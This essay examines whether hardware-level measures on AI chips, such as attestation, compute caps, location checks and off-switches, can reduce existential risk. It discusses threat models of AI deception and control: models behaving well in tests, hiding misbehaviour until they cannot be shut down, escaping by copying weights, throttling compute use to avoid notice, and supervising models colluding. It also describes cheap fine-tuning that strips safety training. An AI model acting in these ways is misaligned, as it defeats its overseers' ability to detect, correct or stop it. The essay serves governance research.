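# Can hardware-level safety measures reduce existential risk from advanced AI?

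## The layers between a chip and a model's behaviour

Hardware-level safety measures for artificial intelligence report on, verify or restrict how people use AI chips. They can be part of the chips themselves, the chips' built-in software or the enclosures around them. Researchers and governments have proposed them for purposes such as catching smugglers and policing international agreements, and some advocates hope they could also lower the risk that advanced AI leads to human extinction. Sceptics doubt this because a chip performs arithmetic, while the danger comes from what a finished AI system can do and what goals it pursues. The question is whether chip-level measures can reduce that danger and, if so, which forms of it.

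Such a function is usually called a hardware-enabled mechanism. Ordinary products already use similar mechanisms. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, gives two examples. The iPhone's hardware stops people from installing unauthorised applications, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the term overlaps with "on-chip governance mechanisms", which some authors use instead.

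*Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. Human extinction is the clearest case, but a world in which people survive in conditions they can never improve would also count.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

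A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers set these numbers through training, which repeats one step many times. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides this step into three phases. In the forward pass, the chip uses the weights to make a prediction from a piece of text. In the backward pass, it calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in that prediction. The optimizer update then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

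Inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, needs only the forward pass. Training also needs the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). Training on a given text therefore takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model over it.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller body of data, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests. It goes through the same three phases, usually with far less computation, and some methods update only a small fraction of the weights. It can still change the model's behaviour considerably.

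### One answer, from the request to the power supply

Suppose that someone asks a chatbot to find a cheap train to Lyon on Friday and put it in her calendar.

The top layer is the task, expressed in words. Agent software, a program around the model, adds instructions from the company that runs the service and passes everything to the model. It then carries out the commands the model writes for outside tools, in this case a timetable search and a calendar. At this layer, the company can read the user's request, the model's output, the tool calls and their results. It can also intervene at specific steps, for example by withholding the calendar tool, requiring the user's approval before a purchase, or blocking an answer.

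The model works on tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. It produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Anyone with the weights can test the model on as many requests as they like, inspect its intermediate numbers and train it further. Interpreting the weights themselves is much harder. Researchers can trace some behaviours to patterns inside a model, but the weights aren't labelled, so nobody can look up whether the model would help with a crime.

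A program called an inference engine turns the weights into a running service. *EdgeALM* (2026) describes a stack for small accelerators (chips specialised for AI) in which the engine schedules the first pass over the user's prompt and then the token-by-token generation. Developers describe the model itself as a series of mathematical operations in a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch. *Adaptive Orchestration for Large-Scale Inference on Heterogeneous Accelerator Systems* (2025) explains that PyTorch detects which accelerator is present and selects suitable code for it, so developers don't have to deal with the details of the hardware. At this layer, the train to Lyon is represented as an array of numbers. An engineer can list the operations and the size of every matrix, and can rewrite any of them.

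Each operation calls a kernel, a small program that does one computational job on the chip, typically matrix arithmetic. Chip makers supply many kernels, compilers generate others, and customers can write their own, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulation. Someone monitoring the kernels could record which ones ran, in what order and with what numerical precision, and could replace one with another. The same matrix multiplication kernel runs whether the model is answering a timetable query, writing a poem or writing malware.

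A driver, which is software on the host computer, passes kernels and data to the chip. Firmware, the chip's own low-level software, starts the chip, manages its power and clock speed, and reports its condition. Manufacturers can lock this layer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes secure boot, which lets a chip run only system software that a designated party, normally the manufacturer, has approved. Many governance proposals start from this feature because system software can constrain everything the chip does afterwards. Software at this level needs little information about what the weights encode. *AEG* (2026), a framework for running models directly on accelerators, flattens the weights into blocks of binary data, and the program that executes the model needs no description of the model's structure.

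The next layer is the circuits. An AI chip contains many cores, each of which applies the same simple calculation, usually multiplication or addition, to a whole array of numbers at once. Designers fix what the circuits can do before the factory makes them. An owner can later change their speed and voltage or switch parts of them off, but cannot redesign them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over its links, and measures its power use.

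Chips are mounted on circuit boards inside servers, and a fast network connects the servers into a cluster. Answering the query about the train may need only a few chips, whereas training a leading model takes tens of thousands or more at once. The cluster's operator can measure how much data passes between machines and in what pattern, and can control which machines exchange data and how fast. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that large training runs will stand out at this level because they keep the load on the chips fairly constant, the chips communicate in regular patterns, and little data moves to or from the internet.

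The last layer is the building, with its locks, cooling and electricity supply. Its electricity meter shows only total consumption. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day according to figures Ansari cites, or an average of 150 kilowatts. The owner or a government can cut the power, which stops every job in the building, including harmless ones such as a timetable query.

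### What hardware can register

From the firmware downwards, seven sorts of facts are within reach of a hardware-enabled mechanism.

- Operation counts. A chip can count its operations directly, or an outsider can estimate them from the chip's rated speed, its running time and its utilisation. A chip rated at 10^15 operations per second that runs for a day at 40 per cent of that rate performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 operations, or about 3.5 × 10^19.
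- Memory and network traffic. Training writes new values to the weights again and again, while inference only reads them. *Governing Through the Cloud* lists these writes as a possible sign of training, though in 2024 nobody could yet observe them in practice.
- Power, and with it temperature.
- Elapsed time. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), a proposal for a tamper-resistant processor that checks an AI chip's use against updatable rules, includes a protected clock among that processor's inputs.
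- Device identity. The manufacturer can store a secret key in each chip, with which the chip signs messages that no other device could have signed. A signed statement of this sort about the device's identity, its software or a computation it ran is an attestation.
- Approximate location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal outruns light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away.
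- Hashes of the data that the chip handles. A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public mathematical function computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, the smallest change to the file gives a quite different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match.

An observer can often infer the type of workload from these facts. Rahman and Tajdari sampled nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including utilisation, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and data traffic, and built a classifier to detect AI training. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time across nine chip models, without access to any weights or data. Gargiulo and Kulp measured only electrical current, with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings at ten million samples per second, their classifier separated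 training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, which is limited by memory speed and draws less power than the forward and backward passes.

Ansari, however, writes that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. The two claims are compatible because they concern different measurements. Ansari means the power use of a whole facility, where the draw of thousands of chips is combined into one slowly changing total, while the laboratory probe measured a single chip. It is not yet known whether the laboratory result holds for other chips, as Gargiulo and Kulp themselves say.

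All of this describes the kind and amount of computation. It does not reveal what the text means, why the person asked, what the model is capable of, or whether it pursues a goal. Two requests of equal length to the same model, one about trains and one about nerve agents, produce much the same arithmetic, traffic and power draw. A hash identifies a file but does not show how the model behaves. Changing a single weight in its last decimal place changes the hash completely but hardly affects the model's answers. *Governing Through the Cloud* concluded in 2024 that cloud companies could probably classify large workloads and estimate their size, but could not check a workload's code or data without looking at it.

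Signals from a chip can sometimes reveal a model's weights or the text it handles, because the chip processes every weight and token. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier attacks in which researchers recovered a network's architecture and weights from physical leakage, or reconstructed a user's text from the record of which parts of a model had been active. But the researchers needed a method for turning the signal back into weights or text, and they would still have to judge the result by reading the text or testing the model, as they would at the higher layers. Sceptics of hardware controls base their argument on this gap between chip signals and the model's behaviour.

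A chip can also help verify a test run at a higher layer. With the right security features, it can sign a statement that a particular program tested a particular model and produced a particular score. The assessment still comes from the program, but the signature gives a reason to believe that the program really ran. Baker and colleagues point out that even if one verifies beyond doubt that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations, or scored below a certain mark on a risk test, one still needs a separate analysis of whether that limit addresses the danger that prompted it.

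### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari sorts twenty proposed mechanisms by function. Monitoring detects what people use computing power for, verification establishes whether a claim about compliance is true, and enforcement constrains or penalises those who break the rule. One operation counter could serve all three functions. A regulator could monitor computing use by reading the counter every week, or verify the declared size of a training run by comparing it with the count. The chip could also enforce a limit by stopping when the counter reaches it, without a regulator reading the count.

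Verification is the hardest of these to complete because it has two parts. Baker and colleagues distinguish confirming that declared uses of chips comply with the rules from confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Even a perfectly accurate counter on a declared chip does not help find a hidden data centre. Enforcement does not have to follow automatically from verification. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends keeping the two capacities separate, because a fine may be a better response to a proven violation than a shutdown, and a government may have grounds for a shutdown, such as intelligence reports, that no meter would show.

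Four kinds of hardware mechanism bear on extinction risk. The first establishes who holds the chips, mainly by checking where each chip is after its sale. The second limits how much the chips compute, for example through licences that a chip uses up as it works, as CNAS describes, or through a cap on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. The third is meant to prove what the chips computed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes reports on the computation, data and techniques behind a model that outsiders could trust without receiving the weights. The fourth can stop the chips with an off-switch or, as in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), slow a chip that otherwise works at full speed.

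## The argument that hardware is too far from behaviour

Engineers call the levels of a computing system abstraction layers because they can describe and use each level without knowing the details of the one below. The sceptics' abstraction argument is that chip-level controls cannot address extinction risk because they neither detect nor act on a model's capabilities and goals. Several people have made parts of this argument separately, but none sets it out in full, and some of them support hardware controls.

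1. Whether an AI system could cause human extinction depends on what it can do and what goals it pursues.
2. Its capabilities and goals come from its weights and the software around them.
3. Hardware can measure and change only arithmetic, the movement of data, time and place.
4. Models that behave very differently can produce the same hardware readings.
5. Therefore, hardware cannot pick out the dangerous model.
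6. A control that cannot pick out the dangerous model cannot reduce the risk from it.

If all six statements are true, chip-level controls cannot reduce extinction risk. Statement 5 is only about detection, so the conclusion about extinction depends on statement 6. None of the people who made the argument's other points defends statement 6.

Premise 1 fits loss of control best, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. It fits less well when the danger comes from people, such as the state and non-state adversaries CNAS worries will use advanced AI for malicious purposes, because the user's goals then matter more than the model's. A chip cannot detect a user's intentions either, but it can help establish who and where the user is, which may be enough to decide to refuse a sale.

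Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, supports the part of premise 2 about capabilities. In the podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that ChatGPT had become more powerful since its release because people had learned to use it and had connected it to tools such as web browsers. Neither change required a different chip.

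In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) shows how easily changing a model's weights can alter its behaviour. He cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack worked on Llama-2, whose weights anyone can download, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's own service. Gomes concludes that regulators are wrong to focus on the release of weights and should control hardware instead, since anyone who wants to alter or run a model needs a computer.

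For premise 3, Rohlf (2024) names three of the chip readings already described: FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit for counting AI computation), temperature and power consumption. Cloud companies often know even less about their customers' work. Heim said in the interview that they know how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, because they charge for both. Netflix can rent computers from Amazon, a direct competitor in video streaming, because Amazon does not see what Netflix does with them.

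Heim also gave an early form of premise 4. A cloud company cannot tell from the bill alone whether a customer trained ten small models, trained one large model or ran a finished one. Better measurements have since weakened this form, as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can usually distinguish training from other work. A narrower form survives, which is that hardware measurements cannot distinguish two models with the same size and design but different weights.

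### One multiplication, two models

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights. Suppose that the list has 8,192 numbers and the table has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. To calculate one number of the result, the chip multiplies 8,192 pairs of numbers and adds up the products, which takes 8,192 multiplications and 8,191 additions. The result has 8,192 numbers, so the total is

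8,192 × (8,192 + 8,191) = 134,209,536 operations,

or about 134 million FLOP. The calculation uses the dimensions of the table but none of the weights in it. The total is therefore the same whether the weights make the model honest or deceptive. Memory traffic is the same too: at two bytes per weight, the chip reads about 134 megabytes in both cases.

A much smaller table shows how the output can change while the chip does the same work. Suppose the input is the numbers 3 and 2. If the weights are 1 and −1, the output is 3 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 1. If they are −1 and 1, the output is −1. Suppose also that a positive output makes the model admit a mistake and a negative one makes it hide the mistake. The chip performs two multiplications and one addition in both cases. A real model's honesty does not depend on the sign of one number, but the operations for its billions of weights can be counted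 in the same way.

Premise 4 is not exactly true of every physical signal. Some attacks can recover a model's weights from physical leakage because different weights can leave different traces. A deceptive model might also write longer answers than an honest one and so keep the chip busy for longer. Someone could perhaps learn to recognise a particular model's deception from such differences, but they would first need examples of it, which they could get only by studying the model's answers or internal workings. The next round of fine-tuning might then make the pattern useless.

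The multiplication example also gives a rough cost for the attack that Gomes describes. Each weight requires about two operations per token in inference, one multiplication and one addition, and three times as many, about six, in training. For a model with 10 billion weights and ten examples of 1,000 tokens each, one pass over the examples takes

6 × 10^10 × 10^4 = 6 × 10^14 FLOP.

A hundred passes would take 6 × 10^16 FLOP, or two and a half minutes on a single chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which is over 160 million times as much. A meter built to detect large training runs would miss the change, although the model might now help with requests it used to refuse.

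### Heim's version

Heim wrote in a later blog post on the considerations and limitations of hardware-enabled mechanisms that no such mechanism separates "good AI" from "bad AI".

His example of the graphics-card maker Nvidia in Wiblin and Harris's interview helps explain why. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many of the company's graphics cards that gamers could not get them, so Nvidia wrote firmware that detected Ethereum mining and slowed the card. This was feasible because all the miners ran the same algorithm, which accessed memory in a distinctive pattern. Heim considers the same approach much harder for AI because nobody knows what future AI systems will look like, and the pattern changes with the model's size and the mathematical functions it uses. Developers could also deliberately disguise the pattern.

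Even the mining detector could show only that someone was mining, not whether they were doing it to pay for a holiday or a crime. Similarly, a perfect detector of AI training could not show what the training was for.

In his post, Heim concludes from this that a designer should begin with a threat model, which describes who or what causes the harm, by which steps and with what resources. The threat model determines the assurance, the specific claim that the mechanism has to guarantee. The designer should choose the mechanism only after defining the assurance.

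A location check could support the assurance "this chip is in Malaysia", which would be useful against a smuggler who buys chips there and ships them to a country under an export ban. To guard against a model that behaves well in tests but pursues a different goal after its release, one would want the assurance "this model has no hidden goals". No function of a chip can establish that, and researchers who can examine the model directly have no dependable way to establish it either. Hardware could support a weaker assurance, such as "the developer tested this model before releasing it" or "nobody used these chips for a training run above a certain size". The designer of the hardware measure would then have to explain why the weaker assurance makes the hidden goal less dangerous.

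Starting with the threat also guards against enthusiasm for hardware itself. Heim said in the interview that policymakers "just always love hardware" and expect it to work. He had changed his mind about how much control over computing power could achieve, and had come to see it as a tool for seeing who has chips, giving chips to some people and withholding them from others, and helping to enforce rules. A government can decide that training runs above a certain size should trigger some action, but other experts have to work out what that action should be.

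Heim still did not oppose hardware mechanisms. He thought that knowing the number of chips and hours would already get regulators "a long way", and he was more interested in mechanisms that let developers prove what they had done than in ones that slow chips down. *New Funding Round on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, also mentions "meaningful limitations" on verifying how people use AI hardware, alongside "significant upside".

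### Stopping a machine without understanding it

One reply to the abstraction argument is that a switch can stop a machine without any information about what the machine is doing. This contradicts statement 6, that a control has to pick out the dangerous model to reduce the risk. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* contains a blunt version of this view: "If you control AI hardware, you control AI."

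Heim compared the idea with shutting down an illegal drug market on the internet. If the owner ignores the police and their lawyers, the data centre can shut off the servers, and the technician doesn't need to know anything about the market's software. He suggested that the police should have a similar direct line to cloud companies in case an AI system starts, for example, running a large disinformation campaign.

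Under this reply, the hardware still cannot recognise the danger, so somebody has to notice it and reach the switch in time. That is plausible for a model that criminals are misusing, or one doing visible damage because of bad instructions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Heim, pointed out that this would not work against a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people and with goals that conflict with theirs. Such a system would foresee the shutdown and avoid visible misbehaviour until nobody could switch it off.

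A government could avoid this problem by acting before there is any sign of danger. For instance, it could prevent anyone from assembling enough chips for the largest training runs. It would then not need to identify which models are dangerous, because nobody could build any model of that size. However, society would also lose the benefits of the harmless ones.

Hardware readings may also reveal some dangerous behaviour without revealing the goal behind it. Wiblin asked about a future model that breaks into servers to run more copies of itself. Heim answered that servers have limited capacity and that most data centres already use about 80 per cent or more of theirs, so the copies would displace other work and somebody would notice that their job had not finished. People discovered hidden cryptocurrency miners in a similar way, when their computers slowed down. But the miners' developers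 responded by limiting the software to 20 per cent of the processor. A model could be similarly careful, and one that did its damage while carrying out its assigned task would need no extra computing power.

### Passing information down to the chip

The second reply denies premise 3, at least as a permanent limit. People can test how a model behaves and give the chip the result in a form the chip can check, even though hardware cannot determine the behaviour itself.

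Heim described a licensing system in which experts would test a model for dangerous properties before its release, and cloud companies would refuse to run a model without a licence. The experts would make the judgement, and the companies that control the chips would enforce it. Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* points out that, without technical proof, outsiders cannot know whether a developer has released the model that passed the test or a different one. Secure hardware could provide this proof by signing an attestation of which model it has loaded. The *flex HEGs memo* proposes making a standard evaluation part of the training computation, so that a developer could not skip it.

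This would help against the fine-tuning attack that costs less than $0.20. The attack changes the model's hash, so a chip that runs only approved models would not run the altered version. It also would not run a version with a harmless correction until somebody had tested and approved it. The protection would cover only chips that can check whether a model is approved. Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

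Hardware measures still rely on the higher layers to recognise danger. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, the chip will sign an accurate record of a misleading result. The hardware adds confidence that people have followed the rule. The *flex HEGs memo* argues that this matters for safety rules of any kind, because a government can impose them effectively only if it can be sure that no serious project can evade them. Without that assurance, developers will worry mainly about who might release a more powerful system first.

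### Capability without goals

Other defenders of hardware controls accept that a chip reveals nothing about a model's goals but argue that it can reveal something about its capability. They reject premise 4 for this one important difference between models, because a model trained with far more computation tends to be more capable. They also rely on premise 1, since if a model needs both the ability and a reason to cause a catastrophe, limiting its ability is enough to prevent one, whatever its goals are.

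Rohlf accepts part of this. He dislikes training computation as a measure of capability, but he agrees that larger models do better on standard tests and that the field has not settled on a better measure. He is sceptical of the inference that more capable models are more dangerous. In his view, people often say "capabilities" when they mean safety and assume, without producing data, that larger models are less safe.

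Heim used training computation more cautiously, as an upper limit. A developer who never had enough chips to pass a given threshold cannot have trained a model above it. This approach assumes that dangerous models are large, though some large models may be harmless. It doesn't account for improvements after training, such as the new tools that made ChatGPT more capable. Above the threshold, training computation also doesn't show whether a model is honest or deceptive.

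### The dispute over provable safety

The same division between hardware and behaviour appears in a dispute about formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system with exactly specified rules has a certain property. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have proposed formal verification as the basis for controlling advanced AI.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues that these researchers expect too much from formal verification. A proof applies to symbols, whereas most of the harms they fear would happen in the physical world. The post's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but the proof did not cover the landing as a whole. According to an analysis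 the post cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

Proving that an AI system will not help to create a dangerous virus would be much harder. According to the post, one would have to simulate the virus in entire human bodies, each with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, researchers working at the limit of the technology simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

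A commenter objected that the post criticised a broader claim than its targets had made. Their examples included AI hardware that provably works only in a certain area, stops after a certain time or can be switched off remotely. An engineer can specify these properties exactly, without a model of the human body or a definition of good behaviour.

Omohundro also distinguished between levels in his comments. He wrote that formal verification already works for much software, operating systems and chips, and he treated AI systems and society as separate levels. Another commenter asked whether he thought he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. The commenter thought it would be hard to define "safe" in physical terms and to predict what a complex neural network would do. Omohundro replied that he was concentrating on infrastructure. If people could prove that the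 hardware was secure, they could set firm limits on an AI system's computing power and its ability to copy itself.

The commenter accepted this as a possible supplement to alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals people intend, but objected that a misaligned system might build its own infrastructure in a hidden place that no proof would cover. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the greatest danger before it exists.

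A third participant tried to separate what can be proved about a program from what can't. A programmer can prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time, because that proof concerns only the program itself. But a proof that the program will never send a series of ordinary-looking messages that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database would have to cover everything in the outside world that the program might damage. Geofences and time limits are closer to the motor example, which is why Omohundro's narrower claims are easier to defend.

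*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out, however, that a proof describes a design, and that a buyer cannot easily confirm that a machine matches it. The machine might contain a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect, so even a proven geofence would need physical inspections.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a more general objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A proof of safety requires a model of the world and a definition of safety, and somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He thinks this moves the problem without solving it, and that researchers would do better to ask what they are worried about and why it would or would not happen. Heim also wants the design of hardware mechanisms to begin with those questions.

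Some critics go further and claim that safe behaviour is impossible to prove even in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee mathematically that a sufficiently complex AI system will never perform an unsafe action. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objects to popular summaries that treat their paper as showing that every complex AI system must have unintended consequences. Omohundro answers arguments of this kind by saying that engineers do not need a method that works for every possible program, because they can design particular programs so that a proof is feasible. This is a good defence of a proven off-switch, but it offers much less for a language model, whose weights come from training rather than from a design meant to make a proof feasible.

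### Aligning, detecting and preventing

People who say that hardware is too far from behaviour may mean that it cannot align a model, cannot detect misalignment, or cannot prevent a catastrophe. The arguments above support these claims to very different degrees.

Hardware cannot align a model, and none of the advocates of hardware controls discussed here claims that it can. A chip could halt a training run that leaves out a required safety procedure, but alignment researchers would have to invent the procedure and show that it works.

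The claim that hardware cannot detect misalignment is nearly as strong. Operation counts and memory traffic do not distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one of the same design. Hardware can make the results of a behavioural test harder to fake, and an unexplained load on the chips might expose a model that is using them without permission. But neither method would expose a model that passes its tests and stays within its assigned computing power until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

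Hardware controls might prevent a catastrophe even if they cannot detect or correct an AI system's harmful behaviour. A circuit breaker cannot identify or repair the fault in a heater, but it can prevent a fire by cutting off the current. Chip controls could work similarly if a catastrophe required something they can withhold, such as a very large training run or continued access to a data centre. The comparison fails if the AI system can anticipate the cut-off or no longer depends on chips that anybody controls. Whether hardware can prevent a catastrophe therefore depends on how the catastrophe would unfold, particularly how many chips it would need and who would control them.

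## Which extinction scenarios depend on chips

The table lists six ways advanced AI could lead to disaster, each as a chain of steps. Italics mark the steps where someone, or the AI system itself, needs AI chips. Blocking any one step breaks the chain, and the last column gives an assurance that would block a step.

| Scenario | Steps | Assurance that would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised use | A group or state wants a dangerous model; *it trains one, or steals one and runs it*; the model helps it to make a weapon such as a pandemic virus; the group uses the weapon | "Nobody without permission has enough chips to train or run such a model" |
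| 2. Race | Rivals fear that falling behind means defeat; *each trains larger models as fast as it can*; each skips safety work to save time; *one of them runs a superintelligence* that it cannot control | "No rival is exceeding the agreed limits or skipping the agreed tests" |
| 3. Lawful developer loses control | *A developer trains a model within the rules*; the tests miss the model's real goals; *the developer runs it on its own chips* and gives it important work; the model pursues its own goals and prevents anyone from correcting it | "This model has no hidden goals" |
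| 4. Escape | A model copies its weights out of its developer's computers; *it takes over other machines that can run it*; *the copies keep running and spread*; nobody can find and stop them all | "No chip will run these weights without approval" |
| 5. Little hardware needed | Researchers discover much more efficient methods; *somebody builds a dangerous system on a few ordinary chips*; that person misuses it or loses control of it | "No computer anywhere is running such a system" |
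| 6. Seizure of power | A few people control the leading models; *they run them in huge numbers*; the models replace soldiers and officials who might have refused orders; nobody can remove the new rulers | "No single party can decide what these chips do" |

The seizure of power would be more likely to leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship than to kill them, but Bostrom's definition of an existential risk also covers such a dictatorship.

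*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes the most detailed case for hardware in several of these scenarios. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the tamper-resistant processors with updatable rules that the *flex HEGs memo* proposed. Aarne and Petrie consider putting them either on a few chips of particular concern or on all new data-centre AI chips, and using them for verification alone or for enforcement as well.

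### Chips in the wrong hands

A group needs thousands of chips to train a leading model, and a seller can refuse the order without knowing anything about the model. Unauthorised training is therefore the simplest case for the chokepoint view, which holds that whoever controls the chip supply can prevent dangerous AI without inspecting models.

Verification helps control the supply of chips. A location check, for instance, could deter a customer from illegally reselling chips, because the customer would risk losing future deliveries. But verification only works on people who fear the consequences of being caught. Aarne and Petrie concede that the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to care about sanctions, and that a determined group could smuggle its chips out of the authorities' reach and stop answering questions.

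They therefore also consider chips that enforce rules by themselves. A chip could be designed to work only near a trusted server, or only while somebody keeps renewing its operating licence, a signed permission that expires. It could run only approved models, or block large training runs and certain kinds of biological data. These rules would apply even to a stolen chip.

None of this detects malice. Aarne and Petrie accept the abstraction argument here, since searching a computer system for weaknesses is the same work whether the owner or an attacker orders it. But they think blocking access to chips or to whole categories of work can still reduce misuse.

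How well that works depends on how many chips the group needs. Aarne and Petrie say an attacker would have to compromise many flexHEG chips to evade a limit on training. Fine-tuning or running a forbidden model might take only a few, and getting a powerful model's weights out of the protected system might take only one. Someone who steals a finished model therefore avoids training, the step where control over chips is strongest.

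Defending against theft requires protecting the weights. *Interim Report*, an earlier description of flexHEGs by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), suggests encrypting weights so that only other approved chips can use them. This would not restrict models whose weights are already public. Aarne and Petrie would probably also exempt gaming graphics cards, partly because nobody could recall the millions already sold. They expect malicious groups to keep enough computing power this way for fine-tuning and inference, and rely on keeping the most powerful weights away from those groups.

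### Would rivals keep an agreement?

States that race to build superintelligence already have chips, so refusing to sell them more may not be an option. Neither side can see what the other is doing, so a government that would like to slow down may reasonably fear that its rival will not. Hardware could help by showing that the rival is keeping to an agreement. For this, it only has to detect cheating, not a model's goals.

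Aarne and Petrie list several agreements that could preserve the balance of power. States could limit the size of their models, their training data or their training compute. They could limit their total number of data-centre chips, and tracking sales would be enough for this. They could also share their best models, develop them all in one international project, or give each bloc the power to switch off much of the other's hardware.

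Limits on training compute are among the easiest to implement, but algorithms would keep improving, so the same amount of compute would produce more capable models. A state with more chips could also use its AI systems to find better algorithms faster. Limiting a model's scores on capability tests would address this more directly, but the tests would have to work even if a state tried to make its model look weak.

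Leading states might prefer to promise only that their AI will not threaten anyone's sovereignty, for example by undermining another country's nuclear deterrent. They could then keep most of their advantage. Aarne and Petrie explain that a lagging state might refuse this offer because it would be too far behind to bargain when an unforeseen weapon appeared.

An agreement also has to survive the temptation to cheat. Aarne and Petrie analyse this with a simple game between two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth W. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. If the race resumes, a catastrophe happens with probability p. If there is no catastrophe, the side that cheated first wins with probability q. The expected value of cheating is then W × (1 − p) × q, and neither side gains by cheating as long as

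W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The agreement is stable if 1.5 × 0.9 × q < 1, where q is the probability a government assigns to winning if it cheats. A government would therefore be tempted to cheat only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 74 per cent.

Hardware affects only q. If chips reveal cheating quickly, the other side can respond before the cheat builds a lead, and q stays near one half. The other two numbers represent governments' beliefs and preferences, and the result depends heavily on them. Aarne and Petrie based the 10 per cent on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They doubled the 5 per cent because the survey allowed for states cooperating, and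 because the respondents probably left out smaller catastrophes such as a war between great powers.

The value of 1.5 for W is a compromise. W would be close to 1 for a state that mainly wants to keep what it has, and Aarne and Petrie estimate that it would be between 2 and 10 for a state that values every additional piece of territory as much as the last. With W at 10, even perfect detection does not make the agreement stable at moderate levels of risk. If q is exactly one half, the probability of catastrophe must be above 80 per cent.

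Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0 and the other numbers stay the same, the highest safe value of q falls from 74 to 61 per cent.

The appendix also gives the wrong threshold for p. Setting q to 1 in Aarne and Petrie's own inequality shows that the agreement is stable, however likely the cheat is to win, if p is greater than 1 − 1/W. They write 1/W instead. If winning is worth 4, the chance of catastrophe must exceed 75 per cent, not the 25 per cent their formula gives. The main example does not use this formula, so the mistake doesn't affect it, but readers who apply the formula to very ambitious states will be much too optimistic.

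The game also bears on the choice between verification and enforcement. If chips only report what they do, a state that catches its rival cheating can abandon the limits the same day. But a state that has secretly found a way around chips that enforce the limits can exceed them while its rival is still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable. A year earlier, Petrie and colleagues had given some weight to the opposite argument, that enforcement is valuable when nobody could recover from a violation or when the violator would become too powerful to punish. Extinction meets both conditions. Aarne and Petrie reply that with almost immediate verification, a decisive move would have to succeed within perhaps hours, which they did not find plausible in 2025.

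So the case for hardware safety measures in a race is good, but only for governments that already believe a race could destroy them and want to be sure that their rivals are stopping too.

### When every chip obeys the rules

Suppose a developer buys its chips legally, stays below every training limit and runs every required test. It releases a model that behaved well in those tests, but the model then pursues a different goal using the same approved chips. The location check, the operation counter and the signed test result are all correct throughout.

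Aarne and Petrie propose several rules for this danger. In one, a flexHEG could require developers to use a certain amount of computation to supervise each model, while leaving the method to them. That would stop competitors from saving money by supervising less, but it would not ensure that the supervision was good. A second model that checks the first could miss a deception or take part in it, and the chip would record the same number of operations as if the check had worked.

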